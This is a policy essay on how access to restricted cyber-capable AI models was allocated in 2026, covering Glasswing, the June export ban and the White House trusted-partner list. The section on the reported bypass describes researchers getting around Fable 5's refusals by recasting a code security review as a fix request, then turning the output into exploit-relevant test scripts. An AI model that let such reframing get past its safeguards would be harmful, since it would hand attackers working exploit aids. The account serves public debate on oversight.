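Most of the organisations left out wanted access. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Some banks asked whether JPMorganChase had received an unfair advantage, and a source expected them to raise the question with the US Treasury. Christian Sewing, Deutsche Bank's chief executive, said that everyone was trying to gain access but that it was "right that access is limited for now".

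European officials supported the banks. Michael Theurer, the chief supervisor at Germany's central bank, said that banks could not test their own weaknesses without the model. In an interview reported in *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (Canepa, 2026), he called on the European Commission and European governments to officially request access from Anthropic "or rather the United States". He was asking for access to the technology, not for a European say in who receives it.

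The request had little visible effect for months. In late April, sources expected European banks to get access within days or weeks (Reuters' *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026)). They were still waiting on May 19, although Anthropic had agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system (Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026)). The June expansion reached organisations in Germany, France, Italy and Spain (Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries*). But euro zone banks still lacked Mythos in July, when the European Central Bank told them to strengthen their defences against such models (Euronext).

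Suppliers of operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines, did better. They and their industry groups complained at roundtables in the spring that Glasswing had favoured technology and finance companies (Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026)). Nozomi Networks, which secures such systems, made the same complaint in its *AI Just Changed Vulnerability Discovery Forever* and joined Glasswing in July (CX Today's *Nozomi Networks Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*).

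This resembles the tactic of protecting a tier by admitting its strongest opponents, though Nozomi was never much of an opponent, since its complaint had praised Anthropic's work and objected only to a gap in coverage. Smaller organisations had less to offer as partners. In HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, a former employee of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, argued that Glasswing did nothing for rural electric cooperatives, regional hospitals and small water utilities. Many of them have no security team that could operate the model, so access would not have helped them much. OpenAI's September commitment, which includes training and technical support, comes closer to what they need.

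*Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, made the clearest call for outside rules. It proposed independent audits, mandatory disclosure of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. It also asked how often Mythos raised false alarms. Anthropic later answered part of this question. Reviewers, most of them at outside security firms, checked 1,752 reports on open-source code that Mythos had rated as serious. They found that 90.6% described real flaws and 62.4% described flaws of high or critical severity. However, no rule required Anthropic to publish these figures.

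None of these critics asked for an end to the tier. According to the Schneier essay, more transparency need not mean making Mythos widely available. Simon Willison, an independent software developer with no access, wrote of the restriction, "I can live with that." In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026), he accepted that trusted teams needed extra time to fix flaws.

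### Whether admission changed partners' politics

The partners' published remarks about these programs give no sign that any of them turned against oversight after admission. In May, OpenAI quoted executives from Cisco, Intel, SentinelOne and Snyk, who praised its models and did not mention regulation. The Snyk executive called the partnership "a strategic necessity", which suggests dependence but not a view on legislation. The executives OpenAI quoted in August also discussed only the product.

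OpenAI selected these remarks to promote its program, so the fact that they don't mention regulation is only weak evidence of partners' views on it. Lobbying disclosures and responses to government consultations would be better evidence. Without a comparison of such documents from before and after admission, there is no evidence that the programs changed any partner's position, and little evidence that they didn't.

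Even a documented change would be hard to interpret for some partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and Google also develops rival models. All three would have strong views on AI regulation even without Glasswing. Banks make a better test because they mainly use the technology. JPMorganChase had Mythos from the first day and Deutsche Bank did not, so a divergence in their views on AI regulation after April would at least be worth explaining. But Sewing defended the limit on access while Deutsche Bank was still without it, so if the bank gains access and defends the limit again, admission will not be the reason.

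The partners also may not have valued their lead very much. Morgan Stanley's chief executive, Ted Pick, confirmed in April that the bank had Mythos and added that "there will be other competitive products". OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber the same week. A bank that expects its advantage to disappear has little reason to use money or political goodwill to protect it.

Companies that resell access have a more durable interest. A consultancy in the Daybreak partner scheme can sell clients the results of a model they may not use directly, and it would lose some of that business if OpenAI opened the model to everyone. Anthropic's rules put security firms in a similar position. A firm needs separate approval to serve customers with Mythos, and customers of a managed service may not prompt the model or see its raw output. These firms are building products and services around their access, the kind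 of investment that Pierson thought made policies hard to reverse.

These intermediaries, however, have an interest in defending the restriction itself. Clients need them partly because of the identity checks and limits on use. They might resist wider access, but they would probably welcome strict rules on who may use these models directly. That would make them more like Yandle's bootleggers than a coalition against oversight.

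### Private regulators or useful gatekeepers

Critics say the developers have taken on a public authority's job. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers", and the Schneier essay objected that one company was making "unilateral decisions" about which infrastructure to defend first. The developers can reasonably be compared to regulators in how they treat their customers. For Red Team Access, Anthropic requires an organisation to attest that it does background checks and controls its staff's devices. If too many people use the access, every workspace in the organisation loses it until the number falls. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. But it has no power over anyone who does not want its models, and a firm it turns down can try OpenAI.

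The charge is harder to answer when it concerns people who are not customers. If a company leaves a hospital's software supplier off the list and attackers strike, the patients suffer from a choice they had no say in. When the candidates include foreign banks and government agencies, the choice also becomes a matter of foreign policy, for which a company has no mandate.

Anthropic's defence is that early access got flaws fixed, and the evidence for this is good. The Firefox figures are especially useful because they compare Mythos with a public model on similar code. Extra effort by Mozilla's staff may account for some of the tenfold increase, but the increase is large. Public tools also helped fix flaws. Customers of Claude Security patched over 2,100 in three weeks with Opus 4.7, and OpenAI credited its own scanning product with helping to fix more than 3,000 serious ones by mid-April.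 The security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. Mythos probably gave its users a real lead, but many of the flaws would have been found without it.

The head start was also less useful where nobody had time to write patches. OpenAI's open-source project, Patch the Planet, pairs its models with human reviewers from the security firm Trail of Bits. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the project had identified 858 issues and produced 263 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 143. Software projects that lack time to write patches may benefit more from money and skilled reviewers than from a place on an access list.

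The flaws that were fixed justify giving defenders a head start, but they do not show that the developer had to choose the defenders, since a Firefox patch protects users equally well whoever chose them. The best argument for letting Anthropic choose in April is speed, because no public body had a procedure ready and Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within a year or so. That argument weakens as the programs become permanent.

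Anthropic has improved in one respect on RUSI's tests. In April, it offered little more than a general description of who qualified, but by October it had published detailed requirements for each tier. It has done less to give rejected applicants recourse. They may apply again after seven days, but Anthropic alone still decides, except in the highest tier, where the US government joins the review.

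## The June 2026 export ban and the users who fought it

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models, and the public got one of them back almost three weeks later. A sudden loss of access shows more about what partners would do to keep it than their remarks in product announcements do, because it gives anyone prepared to fight a reason to start. Many people fought, but most of those who can be identified had lost a public product that was three days old. Some of the most privileged users still had an earlier version of Mythos.

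### From release to shutdown

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and met no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

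Amazon's researchers soon found a way around Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. As Herrera and Nolan (2026) recount in *The week that changed AI*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the workaround on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reported.

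At 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic argued that the problem was minor and left them running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

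Andrew Reddie, a public policy researcher at Berkeley, said that a total shutdown "may also serve a political purpose" (Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Whatever Anthropic's motive, the order was about foreigners but the shutdown also cut off American customers, so many more people had a reason to complain.

### The reported bypass

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's research at Anthropic's request. According to her account in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, the researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added new code with planted flaws, and asked Fable to review it for security issues. Fable refused, but it complied when they asked it to fix the code. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into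 scripts that test the patches. Such scripts can also help attackers, because a test that shows whether a flaw is gone may also show how to trigger it.

The two sides disagreed about how much this mattered. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to demonstrate an attack on only one of these flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and Moussouris, who also thought the government had overreacted, was helping Anthropic and later campaigned against the order. Still, Lutnick's letter contained no technical evidence for the opposite view.

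The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, many of them overseas, before Anthropic said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If so, part of the government already wanted to act because the access list had grown, and Amazon's report gave it the opportunity.

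### The legal instrument

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new rule requires. Commerce had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

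The letter relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 permits interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

The order is lawful only if using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Commerce concluded in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already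 covered it.

Commerce's best reply may be that access lets a foreign competitor copy the model by distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough. The rule on releases to foreigners inside the country excludes compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggested that some individual answers could count as controlled technology, such as those that help someone build tools for cyberattacks. That theory better supports restricting dangerous answers than banning the whole model.

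Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Once the letter was public, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said the order was "on very shaky legal ground". Its worldwide scope was especially hard to justify, because it relied on a provision about Russian and Chinese military intelligence to keep even Canadians from using a coding tool. Legion LegalTech, an ordinary Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23.

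### The open letter

On June 14, two days after the shutdown, a group of security experts led by Alex Stamos published an open letter to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, is now chief product officer at the AI security company Corridor. The group asked the government to lift the order and commit to "an open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing the risks of AI.

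Turner's *Cyber Leaders Warn Anthropic Ban Could Weaken Defenders* quotes the signatories as writing, "Not all of us agree that AI regulation is the right way forward". The signatories still set four conditions for any rules on models. The rules should be based on scientific evaluations, with input from industry and academia, and come from a democratic rule-making process. Officials should enforce them openly and fairly, give companies time to fix problems, and use them only as far as public safety requires.

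Lutnick's order arrived by private letter after a 90-minute warning, so it failed the conditions on rule-making and on time to fix problems. But the four conditions include no exception for emergencies, and writing a rule takes months. A government that followed them strictly could not stop a dangerous model within hours unless it already had a rule for doing so. Anthropic endorsed a stronger power than the signatories did, saying in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a fair and transparent process set by statute.

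The signatories also argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They said anyone could reproduce Amazon's findings with GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models or Kimi 2.7, an open-weight Chinese model. Yet they complained that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders. These claims are in tension, because defenders who can do the same work with Kimi have not lost much. Joshua Saxe, a signatory and chief technology officer at Abundant Security, came close to reconciling them in Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic’s security models* (2026). He thought Mythos was almost certainly the best model for finding security bugs but only "an incremental advance" over what was already available.

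That is a fair description of Fable, which left most risky requests to the older Opus 4.8. It is less convincing for Mythos 5, which was much better than Opus 4.8 at writing exploits. The signatories therefore had a stronger case for bringing back Fable than for bringing back both models.

### Who signed

The letter gained signatures quickly. iTnews counted 42 and Reuters reported more than 50 on June 15. The next day, Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported more than 80, and PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* later reported more than 120. The highest figure, over 300, is less reliable because it comes from Corsummit (2026), a little-known website.

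Press reports often described the signatories by their employers, which included Adobe, NVIDIA and Zoom. But the letter listed affiliations "for reference only", so an NVIDIA employee's signature did not commit NVIDIA to anything.

Turner names 15 signatories. Only one of them, Abhishek Arya of Google, worked for a company that Anthropic had announced as a Glasswing launch partner. Nine founded or worked for other companies, nearly all in security, such as Sophos, Veracode and Socket. Anthropic has not named all of Glasswing's members, so some of these nine may have had Mythos through their companies. The other five were academics or policy experts, including Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University and Bruce Schneier. All 15 could have used Fable as ordinary customers for three days. The named signatories, who are prominent people and not a random sample, seem to be mostly security professionals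 who had lost a public tool, though perhaps a few also had access to Mythos.

Signing also took almost no effort. Olson's theory is about campaigns that somebody has to pay for, and signing a letter is weak evidence that someone would fund months of lobbying. Legion LegalTech made a larger commitment by going to court, but it had no special access to protect. The signatories also had not had time to build much around Fable, so Pierson's explanation hardly applies.

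Some privileged users had less reason to object to the ban. Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos confirmed that they still had Mythos Preview, the April version, while the ban was in force (The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). The EU agency ENISA had an invitation to join Glasswing but learned that it would not get access. The order did not specify which existing members could keep the preview, so Anthropic seems to have decided case by case.

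Amazon, a Glasswing launch partner, had more influence on events than any other access holder, because its warning led to the ban. The simplest explanation is that Amazon reported what it considered a danger. It may have had a motive to protect its early access, since Fable had just made a version of the Mythos model available to everyone. But it had also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sold Anthropic's models through its cloud service, and the order removed Mythos 5 as well. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models.

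### The approved organisations

On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain "trusted partners", listed in an attachment called Annex A, use Mythos 5 without a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number at more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic could use the model too. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter left the ban on Fable in place, so for four days the partners could use the more dangerous version, but nobody outside the company's control could use the one with stronger safeguards.

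| Users | Lost on June 12 | Access restored |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations in Annex A | Mythos 5, if they already had it | From June 26 |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Both models | Mythos 5 from June 26, Fable 5 after June 30 |
| Fable customers in the US and abroad | Fable 5 | From July 1 |
| Other Glasswing partners | Mythos 5, if they already had it | Still under discussion on June 30 |

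Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that political appointees were choosing companies one by one, with "No law. No process. No oversight" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Commerce had not published its criteria, so a company left off the list had no way to know why.

If early access makes organisations loyal or silent, those in Annex A should have stopped campaigning once they had it. There is too little evidence to tell whether they did. They had early access for only four days, including a weekend, before the government dropped the remaining controls. Axios, Semafor and the Associated Press quoted none of them on whether others should get access. Even if they were silent, that would be weak evidence unless they had spoken up before June 26, and few organisations had, because the letter's signatories signed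 as individuals.

Anthropic did keep asking, and its spokesperson said on June 26 that the company would work to expand access to Mythos and bring back Fable. Olson's theory predicts this division of labour, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had lost its main new product, while each partner had lost one tool among several.

### Why the government lifted the ban

The talks between Anthropic and the government are the best-documented cause. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily, but by June 16 they had reached an impasse. On June 18, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore both models and jointly develop a way to judge how dangerous a bypass was. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick credited "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and future releases.

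Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government early access to important new models, staff to help test them, and computing power for joint research. When Lutnick removed the remaining controls on June 30, the terms included finding and fixing security risks and reporting malicious activity (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

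The government's technical need for the new filter is less clear. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the filter may have mattered less as a technical fix than as a concession that let officials lift the order without admitting they had been wrong to impose it.

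Public criticism could also have contributed to the reversal by making the ban more embarrassing to maintain. Several news outlets attributed the reversal to industry criticism and fears of losing ground to foreign rivals, but The Next Web noted that this was analysis, not the official explanation. The government also had its own reason to end the dispute quickly, because a long ban could have damaged confidence in the American AI industry. The lawsuit, filed a week before the ban ended, added to the pressure.

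The terms of the settlement suggest that the open letter had limited influence. The letter first demanded the return of the models, which Anthropic was also negotiating for. It also demanded an open and scientific process, but two weeks later Commerce issued a list with no published criteria. If the signatories had been decisive, they would probably have won something on procedure. For now, Anthropic's concessions explain the outcome well enough without the campaign. Showing that the campaign shortened the ban would require an official's account of the decision, or a draft order that changed after meetings with the signatories.

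### Two readings of the protest

One reading is that a constituency of AI users resisted oversight. The Commerce Department had imposed a condition on a developer and threatened penalties, which is ordinary oversight. Within two days, a group of users demanded that the department stop. Many of them worked for companies that build on AI models or compete with attackers who do. They asked the government to regulate as little as possible, and some opposed regulation altogether. This reading explains why the protest came so quickly, and why it followed a loss of access and not, say, the government's earlier plans to test new models.

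The other reading, that experts objected to a badly made order, better explains what they asked for. They set out conditions for future rules, which they had no need to do if they simply wanted their tool back. They also told the government that a free Chinese model could do much the same work, which people guarding a valuable privilege would hardly have done. This reading also explains why professors signed. Schneier's blog had earlier published a call for independent audits of Mythos and mandatory disclosure, so his signature is hard to read as hostility to oversight in general. AI Village, a community of AI security researchers that helped draft the letter, stated in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that countries have a right to regulate their companies. Stamos complained that the government had not applied its standard consistently, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict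 other companies' models with similar abilities.

The second reading fits more of the evidence, though the two overlap. Losing the model gave people a reason to examine the order, and they had good grounds to object to it. A rule with published evidence, a hearing and time to comply would be a fairer test. If the same people fought it as hard, the first reading would look much stronger.

Privileged users gained more influence from the settlement than from the protest. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a standard for rating the severity of bypasses. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first measure, since weaker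 models could do the same things. The standard is voluntary, and Anthropic invited other companies to help write it. But if the government adopts it, some of the organisations with the earliest access will have helped decide when officials may take a model away.

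## The White House list of trusted partners

The term "trusted partners" was already in use when Commerce Secretary Lutnick applied it to the organisations in Annex A. On June 2, ten days before the ban on Anthropic's models, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers and officials to choose such partners together. By September, companies were competing for a place on the White House's list, but the White House would not publish its members or criteria.

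### What the order provides

Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Developers and officials select these partners together. The stated purpose of giving the partners early access is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

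The order does not define a trusted partner. It also sets no limit on how long partners can have access before everyone else and no date for general access, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out. The 30 days are a wait before release to the partners, although press reports described them as a wait before public release. In principle, a developer and the government could agree to limit a model's release to the partners indefinitely.

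Under Section 3(c), the order does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new models. Section 5(c), a standard disclaimer, states that the order gives nobody a right enforceable in court. A developer may therefore decline to take part, and a company left off the list has no claim under the order.

The order is meant to benefit rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as well as large companies. It directs the cybersecurity agency CISA to help them obtain security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Critics had said that Glasswing neglected these kinds of organisation.

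### The cancelled signing

The White House had first invited technology executives to a signing ceremony in May, then cancelled it a few hours before the start. Phone calls from David Sacks, by then a former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders reportedly led to the cancellation, according to *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026). The most prominent public objection to the draft was that it would slow American developers in their race with China. A narrower worry was that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement. Twelve days later, Trump signed a version that cut the government's access period from 90 days to 30 and kept the statement that it did not create a licensing requirement.

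A few well-connected people delayed a check on developers and helped shorten it by two-thirds. Peltzman's model predicts this kind of result, in which opponents weaken a measure without defeating it. But the callers do not fit the theory about access holders, because they objected to a government review before release, and nobody yet held a place on the list the order would create. Sacks and the others could have made the same calls even if Glasswing had never existed.

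The developers welcomed the final text. Within days, OpenAI promised to give the government early access to its covered models, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the order "gets the balance right". Anthropic called the order an important step. Tillipman suggests that the companies expected to help write the terms, and that accepting a voluntary system was their best argument against a compulsory one.

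They also wanted to sell to the government. An agency can give a bidder credit for taking part in the reviews, and later make participation a condition of the contract. FedRAMP, a security program for cloud services, developed in a similar way. It began as guidance to agencies, soon became a practical requirement for selling to them, and eventually entered statute. The executive order could follow the same path without any law that mentions a licence.

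### GPT-5.6 and the approval of partners

The first clear test came on June 26, the day Lutnick restored Mythos 5 to the organisations in Annex A. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. The company said the government had requested the limited release. Altman opened his post about it with "Bad news" and explained that OpenAI had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

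The partners therefore had a lead of about two weeks over customers who would otherwise have received the model on the same day. OpenAI did not want to give them this lead, because it wanted to sell to everyone. In Olson's account, the largest beneficiary does most of a group's lobbying. Here the partners could not count on OpenAI to defend their early access, since OpenAI was trying to end it.

On July 17, CNBC reported that the White House was deciding which companies got new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. CNBC's two sources disputed the White House's description of participation as "voluntary", as Constantin (2026) recounts in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Both accounts could be true if developers can choose whether to join but need approval for their partners once they do.

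Government records support this reading. In October, the administration listed 28 messages to AI developers that identified partners "cleared" for access before release. It said the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office (Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026)). Developers seem to propose customers for officials to approve, so an organisation may have to please both, and "picking" partners slightly overstates the government's role.

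### Whether this amounts to licensing

Under a licensing system, acting without permission is normally illegal. No rule prohibits a developer from releasing a covered model without a review, and the order explicitly disclaims such a rule. The argument for calling the system "de facto licensing" depends on what might happen to a developer that refused a review.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single one did. The export order had shown OpenAI that the government could remove a rival's models within hours, so a request two weeks later carried an implicit threat. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the day GPT-5.6 came out, had similarly concluded that the order established an involuntary system of approval. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights'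 *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* takes a milder view. It accepts that the order rules out compulsory licences, but says that the government's benchmark provides the groundwork a workable compulsory system would need.

OpenAI's behaviour fits the first account fairly well. The company had agreed to show the government its models, but it also turned away paying customers, which the agreement didn't require and which it complained about. Fear of an export order could explain this, but OpenAI also wanted government contracts and may have thought a short delay reasonable. The system also has a large gap, because the government's later framework exempts open-weight models. A true licensing system for dangerous capabilities would be unlikely to exempt them, since nobody can recall them after release.

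### Gold Eagle and the August framework

The executive order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, called Gold Eagle, which the administration announced on July 14. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure may join voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws, checks that they are real and decides which to patch first. This addresses a problem that arose in Glasswing, where models found flaws faster than people could fix them.

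The government did not disclose who participates in Gold Eagle or the terms on which they joined. The clearinghouse depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some legal risks when they share information about threats. The act was due to expire on September 30, and a senior official said that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) reports that industry groups called for an extension, the House attached a ten-year renewal to its defence bill, and Senator Rand Paul refused to let renewal advance without unrelated changes. In August, the Senate passed a stopgap that would extend the act to December 11.

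The permission to share information had a sunset, a date on which it would end unless renewed, so supporters of information sharing had to argue for it in public. The trusted-partner list has no such date, so its members never need to win a vote or explain why the arrangement should continue.

The administration finished the voluntary framework for reviewing models by its August 1 deadline, but would not disclose its contents or who had read it (Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Most of what is publicly known comes from Axios' reporting, which Protect Democracy summarises. The framework covers closed models whose advanced capabilities could threaten national security, without clearly defining either term. During the government's review, the developer would hold the model in a secure environment, restrict its own employees' access and log every use. Officials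 from several parts of the administration would share responsibility for the review.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that leading technology companies discussed the framework at the White House on August 4. Open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). They may have lost little, since the framework exempts their models. But firms that build products on closed models need to know when those models might be delayed or restricted, and they were not included either.

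### The scramble for places

The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the list in September as among the "hottest tickets in corporate America", though people outside the administration did not understand how it worked. Just Security reports that the law firm A&O Shearman had already noticed in June that the order contained no criteria for trusted partners, and had urged companies to approach the relevant agencies "proactively" to position themselves for selection.

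That was sensible advice, because a company with no published standard to meet is better off spending its money on getting to know the gatekeeper. The scramble is good evidence that companies value access and will work to get it, but it doesn't show that they will oppose oversight once they have it.

On September 1, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices, seeking the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the system (Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026)). The government first responded with 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

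The two sides agreed in September on producing the key documents, but the administration then declined to hand them over, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of October 30, the administration withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages: the seven-page framework, a seven-page draft of the executive order that discussed legal authority, and the 28 messages about cleared partners. The messages ran from June 25 to September 17, an average of more than two a week. Officials were evidently making many separate decisions about access, and an organisation cleared for one model may have to wait again for approval to use the next.

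The government cited national security, confidential commercial information and the same information-sharing act that supports Gold Eagle. The national security exemption covers classified records, but an unnamed White House official had suggested in August that the framework itself was unclassified, adding, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of November 6.

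Later changes have affected how the government tests models more than how it chooses partners. In November, the Associated Press reported that officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). On December 3, the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines under a nonbinding accord, including one for hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026)).

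### Why members might keep quiet

A company with a statutory licence can usually read the conditions, ask for reasons if an agency revokes the licence, and appeal to a court. It can criticise the agency without much risk to its business. The executive order gives trusted partners none of these protections. Lutnick kept the power to change Annex A at any time, and a company dropped from a secret list may never learn why.

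Suppose a bank gains $20 million a year from early access and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing its place each year. Published criteria and a right of appeal would cut that chance to 2%, so they would be worth 8% of $20 million, or $1.6 million a year, to the bank. If the bank's public support made this reform five percentage points more likely, speaking up would be worth $80,000 a year to it. But if speaking up also added one percentage point to the chance that an annoyed official would remove it, the expected cost would be $200,000, so the bank would stay silent even though it wanted the reform.

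A company that hopes to get on the list would make a similar calculation. Firms that have no chance of getting on it, or don't want to, have the least to fear.

According to Just Security, members may instead stay silent because they like the system as it is. A large company that is sure of its influence may gain more from shaping officials' discretion than from a comprehensive law, which would bind it and might admit its rivals. The bank in the example would be in this position if it put its chance of removal at 1%, because a right to appeal would make its place barely more secure and published criteria might let in competitors. Nervous members therefore have a reason to want published rules but not to say so, while confident members have a reason to oppose them.

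Dependence on the government does not always silence a company. Tillipman notes that defence contractors lobbied against a Pentagon cybersecurity program, narrowing it and slowing it for years. Others have sued over certification requirements. But these companies could see the requirements they were fighting, and many of them faced the same ones, so no single critic stood out. A partner that objects to its own removal from an unpublished list cannot see the requirements and stands out because it objects alone.

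Fear of officials could even lead members to support them politically. If the White House asked trusted partners to endorse the framework while Congress debated a replacement, members might think it risky to refuse. There is no record of the White House making such a request.

### The case against discretion and the case for it

The Center for American Progress imagines the administration secretly deciding before an election that the Republican National Committee is a trusted partner and the Democratic National Committee is not, which would give Republicans a better model to campaign with. In another scenario, the president holds back one developer's new model while letting a competitor release one, perhaps a company in which the president's family has invested. The think tank cites the administration's record of using federal power against opponents as a reason to take these possibilities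 seriously.

The election scenario would require the developer to cooperate or give in, and its employees might leak the decision. The order is meant to protect critical infrastructure, and helping a campaign does not obviously serve that purpose. But a party committee is a plausible target for hackers, so officials could present its access as a security measure. They would not need to explain the other party's exclusion, because nobody outside the process would know whether it had been considered. The scenario is speculative, but the order contains no rule that would prevent or expose it.

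Officials have a reasonable argument for some secrecy. They told Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists. A complete list would also help attackers identify power companies or banks that lacked the best defensive tools. Discretion is also faster than rule-making. Officials can amend a list in a day, which is useful when models change every few months. Tillipman, a critic of the system, agrees that the tests must stay secret because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them.

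These reasons justify hiding the test questions and perhaps many of the names, but not the criteria. Anthropic has named some of its partners and published its requirements for Mythos access. Even if the government believes its list needs more protection than Anthropic's, it could still publish the conditions for joining, the number of members and a procedure for appeals.

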